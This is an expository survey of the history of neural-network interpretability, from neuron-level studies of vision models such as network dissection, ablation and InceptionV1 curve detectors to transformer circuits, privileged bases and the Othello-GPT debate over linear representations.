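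Rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it. To check that a network can also learn from rotated activations, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, retrained the later layers of AlexNet on them. Accuracy was 51.7 percent, against 51.9 percent after the same retraining without rotation. The rotated and unrotated layers were about equally useful for the task but differed greatly in how many axes matched a concept. Inspecting only the top images would miss this difference, because some of the rotated directions, such as one for heads, had top images that looked highly consistent but scored lower over the whole dataset.

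This is strong evidence that neurons match concepts better than random directions do, and it fits the idea that ReLU gives such layers a privileged basis. But random directions are a weak baseline. In 256 dimensions, a typical one gives each neuron a weight of roughly 1/16 in size, so it mixes the whole layer together. A well-chosen combination of three or four neurons might match a concept better than any of them alone, and the rotation test doesn't check for this. How well neurons match concepts also depends on training. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, left AlexNet with far fewer detectors and slightly higher accuracy.

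### Deleting selective neurons

Even a neuron that matches a concept perfectly might be unimportant to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested importance by fixing neurons at zero and measuring the damage. They also gave each neuron a class selectivity,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

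where $\mu_{max}$ is its average activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a neuron that is active for only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether more selective neurons matter more by deleting neurons and measuring the damage. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for nearly all of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the same photographs and found that the five that did best on new images withstood deletions better than the five that did worst. They suggested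 that highly selective neurons may even be harmful, and that methods built around them may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that deleting one neuron hardly changes overall accuracy, but they thought this was the wrong thing to measure. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, deleting a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by just 0.06 points. For more than half of the neurons in that layer, deleting the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest loss in any class tended to be greater for more selective neurons. The damage from deleting random directions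 was less concentrated in particular classes.

The same experiments show that a class rarely depends on one neuron. Deleting the five neurons that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40.

Class selectivity is also a poor measure of whether a neuron has a clear meaning. A neuron that reliably detects curves would score low because it helps with many classes. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for such features.

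Deleting a neuron from a trained network can't show whether the network could have learned to work without it, because the other weights developed with the neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised class selectivity during training. The resulting networks performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and some performed better. Networks therefore don't need class-selective neurons to perform well, although a network that has developed them may still rely on them.

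### Concepts as combinations of neurons

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer neurons than there are concepts a network might need to make sense of a scene, so at least some concepts must be represented by combinations of neurons. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already given direct evidence that some late-layer neurons respond to a variety of concepts, including one for which an image computed to strongly activate it mixed a yellow dog with a bathtub.

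For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi fitted a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer, using the same labelled images as Network Dissection, and compared it with the best single neuron on held-out images. The combinations did better on average, and up to four times better for some colours. In outlining a concept in an image, performance peaked at 8 neurons for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Many neurons also contributed to several concepts.

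A fitted combination has a built-in advantage over a single neuron, because a single neuron is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. It can also find a concept that plays no part in the computation, like the probe that finds a "dog detector" one layer too early. The result shows that information about most concepts is spread over several neurons, but it doesn't show that later layers use the same weights to extract that information.

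Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a test of whether the output depends on the direction. To study stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and fits a linear classifier that separates their activations in some layer. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ on image $x$ is then

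$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the vector of activations in layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ turns those activations into the network's score for class $k$, and $v_C^l$ is the concept activation vector. A positive value means that a small push towards "striped" raises the score for, say, "zebra". The final measure is the share of zebra pictures for which the value is positive.

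Even a random set of pictures gives a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the fit, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from one half. This control guards against meaningless vectors, but a vector can still capture something other than its label. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because of the suits and ties in the example pictures.

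Concept activation vectors were meant for answering questions about concepts that someone has already thought of, not for listing a layer's parts. A researcher can make one for any concept that has example pictures, and the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often overlap heavily.

### What was unsettled in 2019

Work up to 2019 found that neurons outperformed random directions but were outperformed by fitted combinations of neurons. These findings are compatible, but they don't show whether later layers depend on single neurons or on combinations. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos argued that research on single neurons had too often relied on claims that no experiment could refute. Their example of a very weak hypothesis is that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function. It is unclear what evidence would count against this, and finding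 such neurons does little to support it, because they could exist without affecting what the network does.

Their strong version tests single neurons against combinations of neurons. If a network relies on single neurons that detect curves, deleting those neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If it relies more on combinations, deleting a curve-selective direction that isn't aligned with any single neuron should do more damage than deleting single neurons. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had run a similar experiment, but they deleted random directions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that causal and mechanistic work is closer to the standard, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable.

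It was also unclear how to find the right directions without naming the concepts first. One option was to use methods that reduce a layer to fewer dimensions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) later reported that these methods had often found directions that encode single features. But they return fewer directions than there are neurons, which is too few to give every concept its own if Fong and Vedaldi's counting argument is right.

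In March 2020 Olah and colleagues still described the field as divided. Many researchers took the existence of meaningful neurons almost for granted, while many others thought the reported examples were mistakes. Olah and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to a lack of clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with the object. They set out to settle the question for individual neurons, starting with curve detectors, for which they offered seven arguments.

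## InceptionV1 and the claim that features are the fundamental unit, 2020

Olah and colleagues treated curve detectors as the first example of a much more general claim, Claim 1: "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions." They also claimed that people can rigorously study and understand these features. Claim 2 was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. Claim 3, universality, was that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks.

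A footnote to Claim 1 of "Zoom In" defines directions as linear combinations of neurons. It says that individual neurons are often the most helpful to talk about, but that other combinations are sometimes more useful, especially when neurons are polysemantic. The glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning anything that assigns a single number to each image. The same entry says that the features in the essay are directions, and often individual neurons.

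Taken literally, this definition makes every direction a feature, including the random ones that matched so few concepts in the rotation test. It also includes polysemantic neurons, which the glossary calls polysemantic features. A layer has infinitely many directions, so the definition doesn't pick out a list of parts. The more substantive part of Claim 1 is that features in neural networks are typically meaningful. A meaningful feature responds to a property of the input that someone can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

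### Directions in the wording, neurons in the practice

Nearly all the evidence came from single neurons in one convolutional network, InceptionV1, which has around 10,000 neurons. According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, InceptionV1 won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet contest, where programs compete to recognise what is in photographs. Distill, the online journal that published the work, introduced the series with the question of what would happen if people simply went through the model neuron by neuron. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, divided reverse engineering into two steps, first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them.

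Researchers had practical reasons to prefer neurons. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) sometimes grouped neurons into weighted combinations and described the drawbacks. The nonlinear function acts on individual neurons, so combinations don't line up with it and are messier to analyze. If researchers use different combinations to explain each neuron, they also have to convert everything back into neurons before they can assemble the explanations into one picture of the model.

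The team sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families that respond to variations of the same thing. Most neurons in the first layer detect colour contrasts or edges at particular angles. About a quarter of those in the third layer respond to lines, and the fifth layer, called mixed3b, has neurons for parted fur, very crude heads and boundaries between objects. Olah reported that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers.

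The team studied some of these neurons for months and others for a few minutes. It suspected that some families of neurons were real, but called others categories of convenience. Many neurons in mixed3b had no simple description.

The team's labels also differed from those of Network Dissection, which scores each neuron against a fixed list of concepts. One neuron correlated best with cats on this kind of score, but the team thought it responded to whiskers pointing left. An expert can choose a label that isn't on the list, but then there is no score to show how well the label fits.

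### Seven arguments that some neurons detect curves

The curve detectors are ten neurons in mixed3b that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each prefers a different angle. They made a good test case because they fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepted, and the reported detectors for ears or faces, which many doubted. Researchers can also draw as many curves as they like. Much of the detailed work in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is on a single neuron, number 379 in mixed3b (3b:379).

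The first of the seven arguments uses feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. For these neurons the result was always a curve, even when the researchers rewarded variety among the images. Everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, so the neuron can't be responding to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs. Without this evidence one might misread neuron 3b:379, because many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks. But an image built to produce an extreme activation is a poor guide to what causes weaker ones.

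The second argument fills this gap with real photographs. The weighted sum that 3b:379 passes to its ReLU averages about −200, and the neuron is active in only 11 percent of cases. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Images that activated the neuron strongly reliably showed curves at the right angle, while images with weaker activations showed curves that were too flat, tilted or broken. The most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle. These results are evidence against the neuron having a second meaning that activates it strongly.

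Weak activations are harder to interpret. Strong activations are so rare that the neuron is barely active or off for most of the images labelled as curves. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, so that one activation of 100 counts as much as a hundred activations of 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total.

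They attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. When they visualised which earlier neurons had excited 3b:379, they found faint curves in many pictures that Cammarata had labelled as having none, and they called the neuron a superhuman curve detector in such cases. They may be right, but this method uses the neuron's own inputs to decide what counts as a curve, so it is weaker evidence than the blind labels.

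The third argument came from drawings of curves, in which the researchers could control everything else that might matter. Some simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The response grew as the researchers gradually rounded an angle into an arc, so the neuron does not respond equally to any shape at the right orientation. Straight edges at the right angle did produce a partial response. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely perceptible changes in angle or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

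The fourth argument is that rotating a photograph shifts the response from one of the ten neurons to the next, which would not happen if they had unrelated meanings. Together the neurons span the full circle, but with noticeable gaps. "Double" curve detectors, which respond at two angles, help fill these gaps. According to *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), dictionary latents fill most of the gaps but still cut one continuous structure into slices.

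The last three arguments depend on weights. They concern how earlier neurons produce the response, how later neurons use it, and whether a person can build a working copy. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that all seven arguments together do not rule out a second stimulus, but they thought any such stimulus must be uncommon or cause only weak activations.

### Reading the curve circuit from the weights

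Curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each earlier neuron to each later one. When two connected curve detectors prefer the same angle, the positive weights trace the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron's activation therefore increases when the earlier one detects a piece of curve at any point along that arc. When the two prefer opposite angles, the weights along that arc are negative.

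In a simplified version, the matching earlier neuron has a weight of 1 in five cells along the arc, the opposite one has a weight of −1 in the same cells, and the constant is −2. A curve in the right place activates the matching neuron at 1 in all five cells, which gives 5 − 2 = 3. A straight line that only touches the arc might activate it in two cells, which gives 2 − 2 = 0. A curve at the opposite angle activates the opposite neuron in all five cells, which gives −5 − 2 = −7, and ReLU turns this into 0.

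Curve detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3b do not, plausibly because of the negative weights from opposite angles. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred angle of the mixed3b neuron, and Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit. Equivariance cuts the work of explanation roughly fiftyfold, because an explanation of one neuron in a family also applies to the rest.

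The grids approximate the network's weights. InceptionV1 first reduces the layer to fewer channels and applies a ReLU, then applies the 5 by 5 grid. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together as if that ReLU weren't there. They also did not understand the role of a long tail of small weights. In the larger weights, they saw no sign of a second, unrelated way to activate the neuron, which is the point of the argument from implementation.

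Probes can find information that the network ignores. Evidence that later neurons use the curve detectors resolves this concern. Later neurons with strong connections to curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and their weights combine the curves as one would expect. This evidence comes from inspecting the connections without changing them.

Olah also reported an intervention on a higher-level circuit. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Over three layers, these two pathways inhibit each other and then both excite neurons that respond to a dog head facing either way. When the team deleted a neuron for a right-facing head with its neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Such a specific error supports the team's description of the neuron much better than a general drop in accuracy would.

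Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their explanation of the curve circuit in *Curve Circuits* by writing a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying them from InceptionV1. The resulting network has around 50,000 parameters. Its curve neurons responded similarly to the originals on drawn curves across a range of radii and angles. An explanation that left out an essential step would not have produced this match. However, the copy handled variations in colour and texture less well than the original, so the explanation does not cover everything InceptionV1 does for natural images.

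### A feature that nobody expected

Researchers would guess at curve detectors in advance, and neuroscientists had already found them in animals. That leaves open whether the method works only for features that people already have in mind. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less intuitive family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a. Each responds to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred areas on the other. A sharp object against an out-of-focus background has this pattern, and so does the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen.

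To explain how earlier neurons produce the response, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table as a sum of a few simple patterns. If $W_{n,p}$ is the weight from earlier neuron $n$ at position $p$, two patterns give

$$W_{n,p} \approx c_{n,1}\,s_{1,p} + c_{n,2}\,s_{2,p}$$

Here $c_{n,k}$ is a nonnegative weight for how strongly neuron $n$ belongs to group $k$, and $s_{k,p}$ is how much that group excites or inhibits the detector at position $p$. One group responds to fine detail and the other to smooth areas, whatever their angle. Each detector combines the same two groups in a different spatial arrangement, with one group exciting it where the other inhibits it.

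The groups are directions rather than neurons. The fine-detail group gives its five main members in the preceding layer weights of 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55. Feature visualization and drawn patterns worked on these combinations just as they do on neurons, so the methods behind Claim 1 extended to directions in general. But the researchers found the groups only by starting from a family of neurons they already understood.

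The next layer uses the detectors mainly for boundaries. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to them, eight help to detect boundaries of some kind. A boundary neuron usually responds whichever side has the finer detail. Voss and colleagues use this to show how multiplying weights across layers can mislead. Suppose fine detail on the left excites one detector with a weight of 1 and inhibits its mirror image with a weight of −1. If a boundary neuron adds the two detectors' outputs, the multiplied weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so fine detail on the left appears to have no effect. But ReLU sets the inhibited detector to zero and leaves the excited one at 1, so the boundary neuron responds.

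### Polysemantic neurons and the car circuit

Olah and colleagues wrote that the typical neuron is understandable, but they also presented clear exceptions. Neuron 4e:55, in the later layer mixed4e, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately rather than blended together. This is evidence against the neuron responding to some subtle property they all share, such as a shape that looks like a pair of eyes.

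Polysemantic neurons make the weights hard to interpret. If two neurons have five meanings each, a single weight between them connects all 25 pairs of meanings, and a path through three such neurons has 125 combinations. A positive weight might exist because the network benefits from linking car fronts to wheels, but the same weight also links cat faces to wheels, perhaps only as a side effect. The weight alone is not enough to determine which link is useful to the network.

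One circuit showed how such mixtures can arise. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars, with positive input from window detectors at the top of its receptive field and wheel detectors at the bottom. The weights then spread the car signal over several neurons in the next layer that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than passing it to a similar car neuron. Because the network had already separated cars from everything else, the mixture can't be due to a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks.

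Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 0) for one breed of dog, (0, 1) for another and (1, 1) for a car. A later neuron that computes ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) gives 1 for the car and 0 for either dog, and one that computes ReLU(*x* − *y*) gives 1 only for the first breed. The two neurons therefore represent three features. However, both breeds together also give (1, 1), as a car does, so the arrangement relies on the two breeds rarely appearing together. Olah and colleagues made this point about cars and dogs in the real InceptionV1 circuit, two years before the general theory of superposition.

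In this layer, "car" is a combination of neurons rather than a single neuron, which fits the wording of Claim 1 but not the practice of studying neurons one by one. The researchers could recognise it because the previous layer had a clean car neuron whose weights they could follow. Olah asked whether there are "hidden features" that nobody sees because they are always small parts of many neurons. Voss and colleagues likewise thought that small weights, which researchers mostly ignore because there are so many, might be an important part of the explanation. Gorton (2024) later found that at least some neurons nobody had been able to interpret do contribute to interpretable features. In 2020, the only proposed solutions were to "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features, or to train networks that don't form mixtures.

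### What Olah and colleagues conceded, and why they made the claim anyway

Deciding which neurons are polysemantic takes human judgement. The dog-head neuron responds to both left-facing and right-facing heads, which look different, but the glossary counts it as a legitimate "multifaceted" feature because both are dog heads. Neuron 4e:55 counts as polysemantic because a cat's face and the front of a car seem unrelated to people. The dog-head circuit gives some independent support for treating the two orientations as one feature, since two parallel pathways visibly join in it, but a network could join two unrelated things by the same mechanism.

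Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer after the curve detectors, appears to detect upward-facing arcs when tested on drawn curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it is better described as a detector for tilted circles, which would explain all three responses. They gave it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be, since people think of abstract shapes and objects as different kinds of thing, and this layer lies in the transition between them.

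The evidence for universality was weaker than the evidence for individual features. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several architectures, including AlexNet and a residual network, and in models trained on pictures of places. They couldn't say whether these low-level features were typical. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* added evidence for the family it studied, reporting similar neurons in three other networks, all between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the layers.

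*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a curve feature in a vision transformer and again found colour contrasts feeding into lines and lines into curves. Finding the same route to curves in such different architectures is stronger evidence than finding curve detectors in another convolutional network, but it still concerns simple shapes. Olah also noted that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features, which counts against any version of Claim 1 that covers all neural networks.

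Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them with three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things, and that each cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism. Biologists still accept both ideas. He also held that cells form much as crystals do, which is badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw a lot of value in stating a strong version of something one may believe, even if it might turn out to be wrong, as Schwann's third claim did.

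The comparison supports stating a bold claim but is not evidence that the claim is true. It is also imperfect, because a microscope shows where one cell ends and the next begins, while directions in activation space have no comparable boundaries between them.

The defence also works best for falsifiable claims. Olah and colleagues pointed out that statements about small circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Claim 1 is harder to falsify. If a neuron turns out to be polysemantic, one can reply that the real features are other directions in the same layer, and Olah and colleagues had no general method for finding those directions.

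## Transformers and the move from neurons to directions, 2021 to 2023

Claim 1 was about directions, but researchers could mostly study InceptionV1 through its neurons. Neurons were not enough for studying transformers, because much of a transformer's information passes through the residual stream, which has no neurons, and the neurons in its MLP layers turned out to be hard to interpret.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw good reasons to expect individual MLP neurons to correspond to features. The nonlinear activation function should encourage features to align with neurons, and each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so more features could have their own neuron. In practice, the team struggled even to form hypotheses about most neurons. The exceptions were about 5 percent of the way through the model and often responded to clusters of short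 phrases with similar meanings. The team therefore turned to small attention-only models and looked for other units.

### The residual stream as a shared channel

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying the stream's vector by one matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its own result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. If an earlier layer writes with $W_O$ and a later one reads with $W_I$, the product $W_I W_O$ gives the earlier layer's direct effect on the later one, however many layers lie between them.

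Neurons in a transformer communicate through a residual stream that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. At the midpoint of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain about the same number. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, which may mean that they free up space in the stream by deleting the information they read.

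An attention head uses a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. It has two separable jobs, choosing which tokens to take information from and determining what to move. If $x_i$ is the stream vector of token $i$, then

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, computed from the scores. Textbooks treat $W_Q x$, $W_K x$ and $W_V x$ as three separate vectors, the queries, keys and values. But only the two products in brackets affect the result, so Elhage and colleagues took the products as their units.

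Multiplying out the weights of a model with one attention layer gives tables that link tokens directly to predictions. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has about 2.5 billion entries. The tables also explained some odd errors. A head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because separate matrix products determine where the head attends and how the attended token affects the prediction.

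"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) describes pairs of heads that continue repeated text in a model with two attention layers. A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each token's residual stream. A head in the second layer uses this information to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that the same token comes next. These "induction heads" worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on familiar phrases.

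Heads and matrix products therefore explained real behaviour without reference to neurons. However, a head is a coarse unit that can move many kinds of information. Elhage and colleagues thought the clearest way forward for the MLP layers still required interpretable neurons.

### Why the axes of the stream mean nothing

The claim that the stream has no privileged basis has a short proof. Choose any rotation $R$. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, including the table of starting vectors, and multiply every matrix that reads from it by the inverse, $R^{-1}$. The stream is a sum of what the layers have written, so its vector changes from $x$ to $Rx$. The next layer then receives

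$$(W_I R^{-1})(R x) = W_I x$$

which is what it received before. It computes the same result, and so does every later layer, including the final matrix that turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

Suppose a layer writes (1, 2) to the residual stream and a later neuron reads it with weights (3, 1), which gives 3 + 2 = 5. Rotating both by a quarter turn changes (1, 2) into (−2, 1) and the weights into (−1, 3), and the neuron still gets 2 + 3 = 5. The two models behave identically and have the same value along the reading direction, but the first element of the stream changes from 1 to −2. A direction in the stream can therefore carry meaning even though an individual element can't.

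The proof fails inside an MLP layer because ReLU is applied between the two matrices, and its effect depends on the choice of axes. Reordering the neurons doesn't change what the layer computes, but other rotations generally do. Neurons are therefore special, but features don't necessarily line up with them.

Layer normalization complicates the proof for the residual stream. Before a layer reads the stream, normalization subtracts the average of the vector's elements, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned constants to each element. One can merge everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. The divisor varies from token to token, but once this is done it depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. The proof therefore holds for rotations, but not for transformations that stretch the space.

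### An attempt to keep neurons as the units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons interpretable by changing the network. They replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction is close to 1 for an element much larger than all the others and small for elements well below the largest. The function leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This means a feature loses most of its strength if it is spread over many neurons but keeps it if it has its own neuron.

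The change alone made a model perform like one 30 to 50 percent smaller. An extra layer normalization after the new function restored the performance.

Some of the researchers read about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron. Without knowing which model the neuron came from, they spent a minute or two deciding whether a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, one with the change and one without it at each of five sizes. In models of 1 to 40 layers, the change raised the share of neurons that seemed interpretable from about 35 to about 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it raised the share only from 33 to 42 percent. Elhage and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than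 two minutes to recognise.

Some of the neurons were very specific. Three responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and another responded to numbers that count people. Some neurons in small models seemed to correspond to several narrower ones in larger models. For example, a smaller model had a neuron for hexadecimal text where a larger one had neurons for particular hexadecimal characters.

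The extra normalization also allowed other features to escape notice. Layer normalization gives the same result if one multiplies the whole vector by a positive number, and the sum in SoLU's denominator is the same for every neuron. It therefore cancels:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

For example, SoLU shrinks (2, 2, 0, 0) to about (0.88, 0.88, 0, 0), but normalization turns both vectors into (1, 1, −1, −1). Researchers inspected the activations before normalization, so a feature spread over several neurons could look negligible to them and still reach the next layer at full strength.

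One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples and found many more that were unrelated to those words after normalization than before it, especially among weak activations. The check was informal and unblinded. Elhage and colleagues took this result and the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, the idea that layers represent more features than they have neurons.

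The researchers later lost confidence in the measure. A neuron's strongest activations show whether it has one meaning when it is very active, but further experiments made the researchers doubt that this predicts much about its weaker activations. The 60 percent figure is therefore not evidence that 60 percent of the neurons had only one meaning.

### Residual streams with special axes after all

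Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain elements of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, which would not be expected if the stream's axes were arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 elements sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value.

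They also wanted a test that didn't depend on a threshold. If every feature points in a random direction, the elements of a stream vector should look like draws from a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur:

$$\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of elements and $\bar{x}$ is their average. A normal distribution gives 3. The vectors in the model's streams gave far more, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the original axes differed from random ones.

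The extreme values remained when the researchers trained a model with a version of layer normalization that works the same in any rotated coordinates. They had suspected standard layer normalization because subtracting the average and scaling each element both depend on the axes. Another possible cause was rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. To test this, they rotated the trained model's matrices as in the proof. Its predictions got worse by only a tiny amount, which confirmed the rotation argument on a real network.

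They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. Something in training favoured those coordinates, although the network could work well without them.

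The main remaining suspected cause was Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting weights during training. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. Adam also divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), plain gradient descent steps in proportion to (−3, −4), while Adam's first step is proportional to (−1, −1). In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam steps along (−1, 0), which is (−0.6, −0.8) in the original coordinates. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike plain gradient descent's.

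Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared Adam with plain gradient descent and concluded that Adam was the cause. Caples, who worked on the follow-up, explained that plain gradient descent treats all directions alike, so a model trained with it would have special axes only if it happened to start with them, which is unlikely. How Adam leads features to line up with the axes is still unclear.

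These findings don't make the residual stream's individual elements good units. The rotation argument is about which models behave identically, and Adam affects which of those models training produces. A few dozen unusually large elements out of 1,280 also don't come close to fully describing what the stream represents.

### The Othello exchange

The view that transformers represent features as directions, and combine them by addition, became known as the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trace it to the work on word-vector arithmetic. A small transformer trained on Othello provided a clear test of the hypothesis. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the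 player's own, so a single move can change squares far away.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model was given only the list of squares played so far and had to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. When they removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 percent, which memorising games can't explain.

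They then tried to read the board from the stream. Linear probes, which fit one direction each for black, white and empty on every square, were wrong at least 20.4 percent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 percent for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time in the best layer.

To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the stream step by step until the nonlinear probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting wrong and missing moves as errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the change. On boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

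This was a serious problem for the hypothesis, because the model clearly used the board and no direction seemed to represent it. Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Olah predicted the probe was doing calculations on a simpler, linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original study, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

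Nanda found the answer through a neuron that seemed to detect a white disc on D1 with a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and the same pattern with the colours reversed on even moves. The model plays both sides, so it was apparently tracking which discs belong to the player about to move.

Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $s$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The product $m \times s$ is then 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A direction that represents $m$ matches the disc's colour on half the moves and has the opposite sign on the other half. No weighted sum of $m$ and $s$ gives their product, just as no weighted sum solved the picture-and-rule task in the work on mixed selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' probe had done so.

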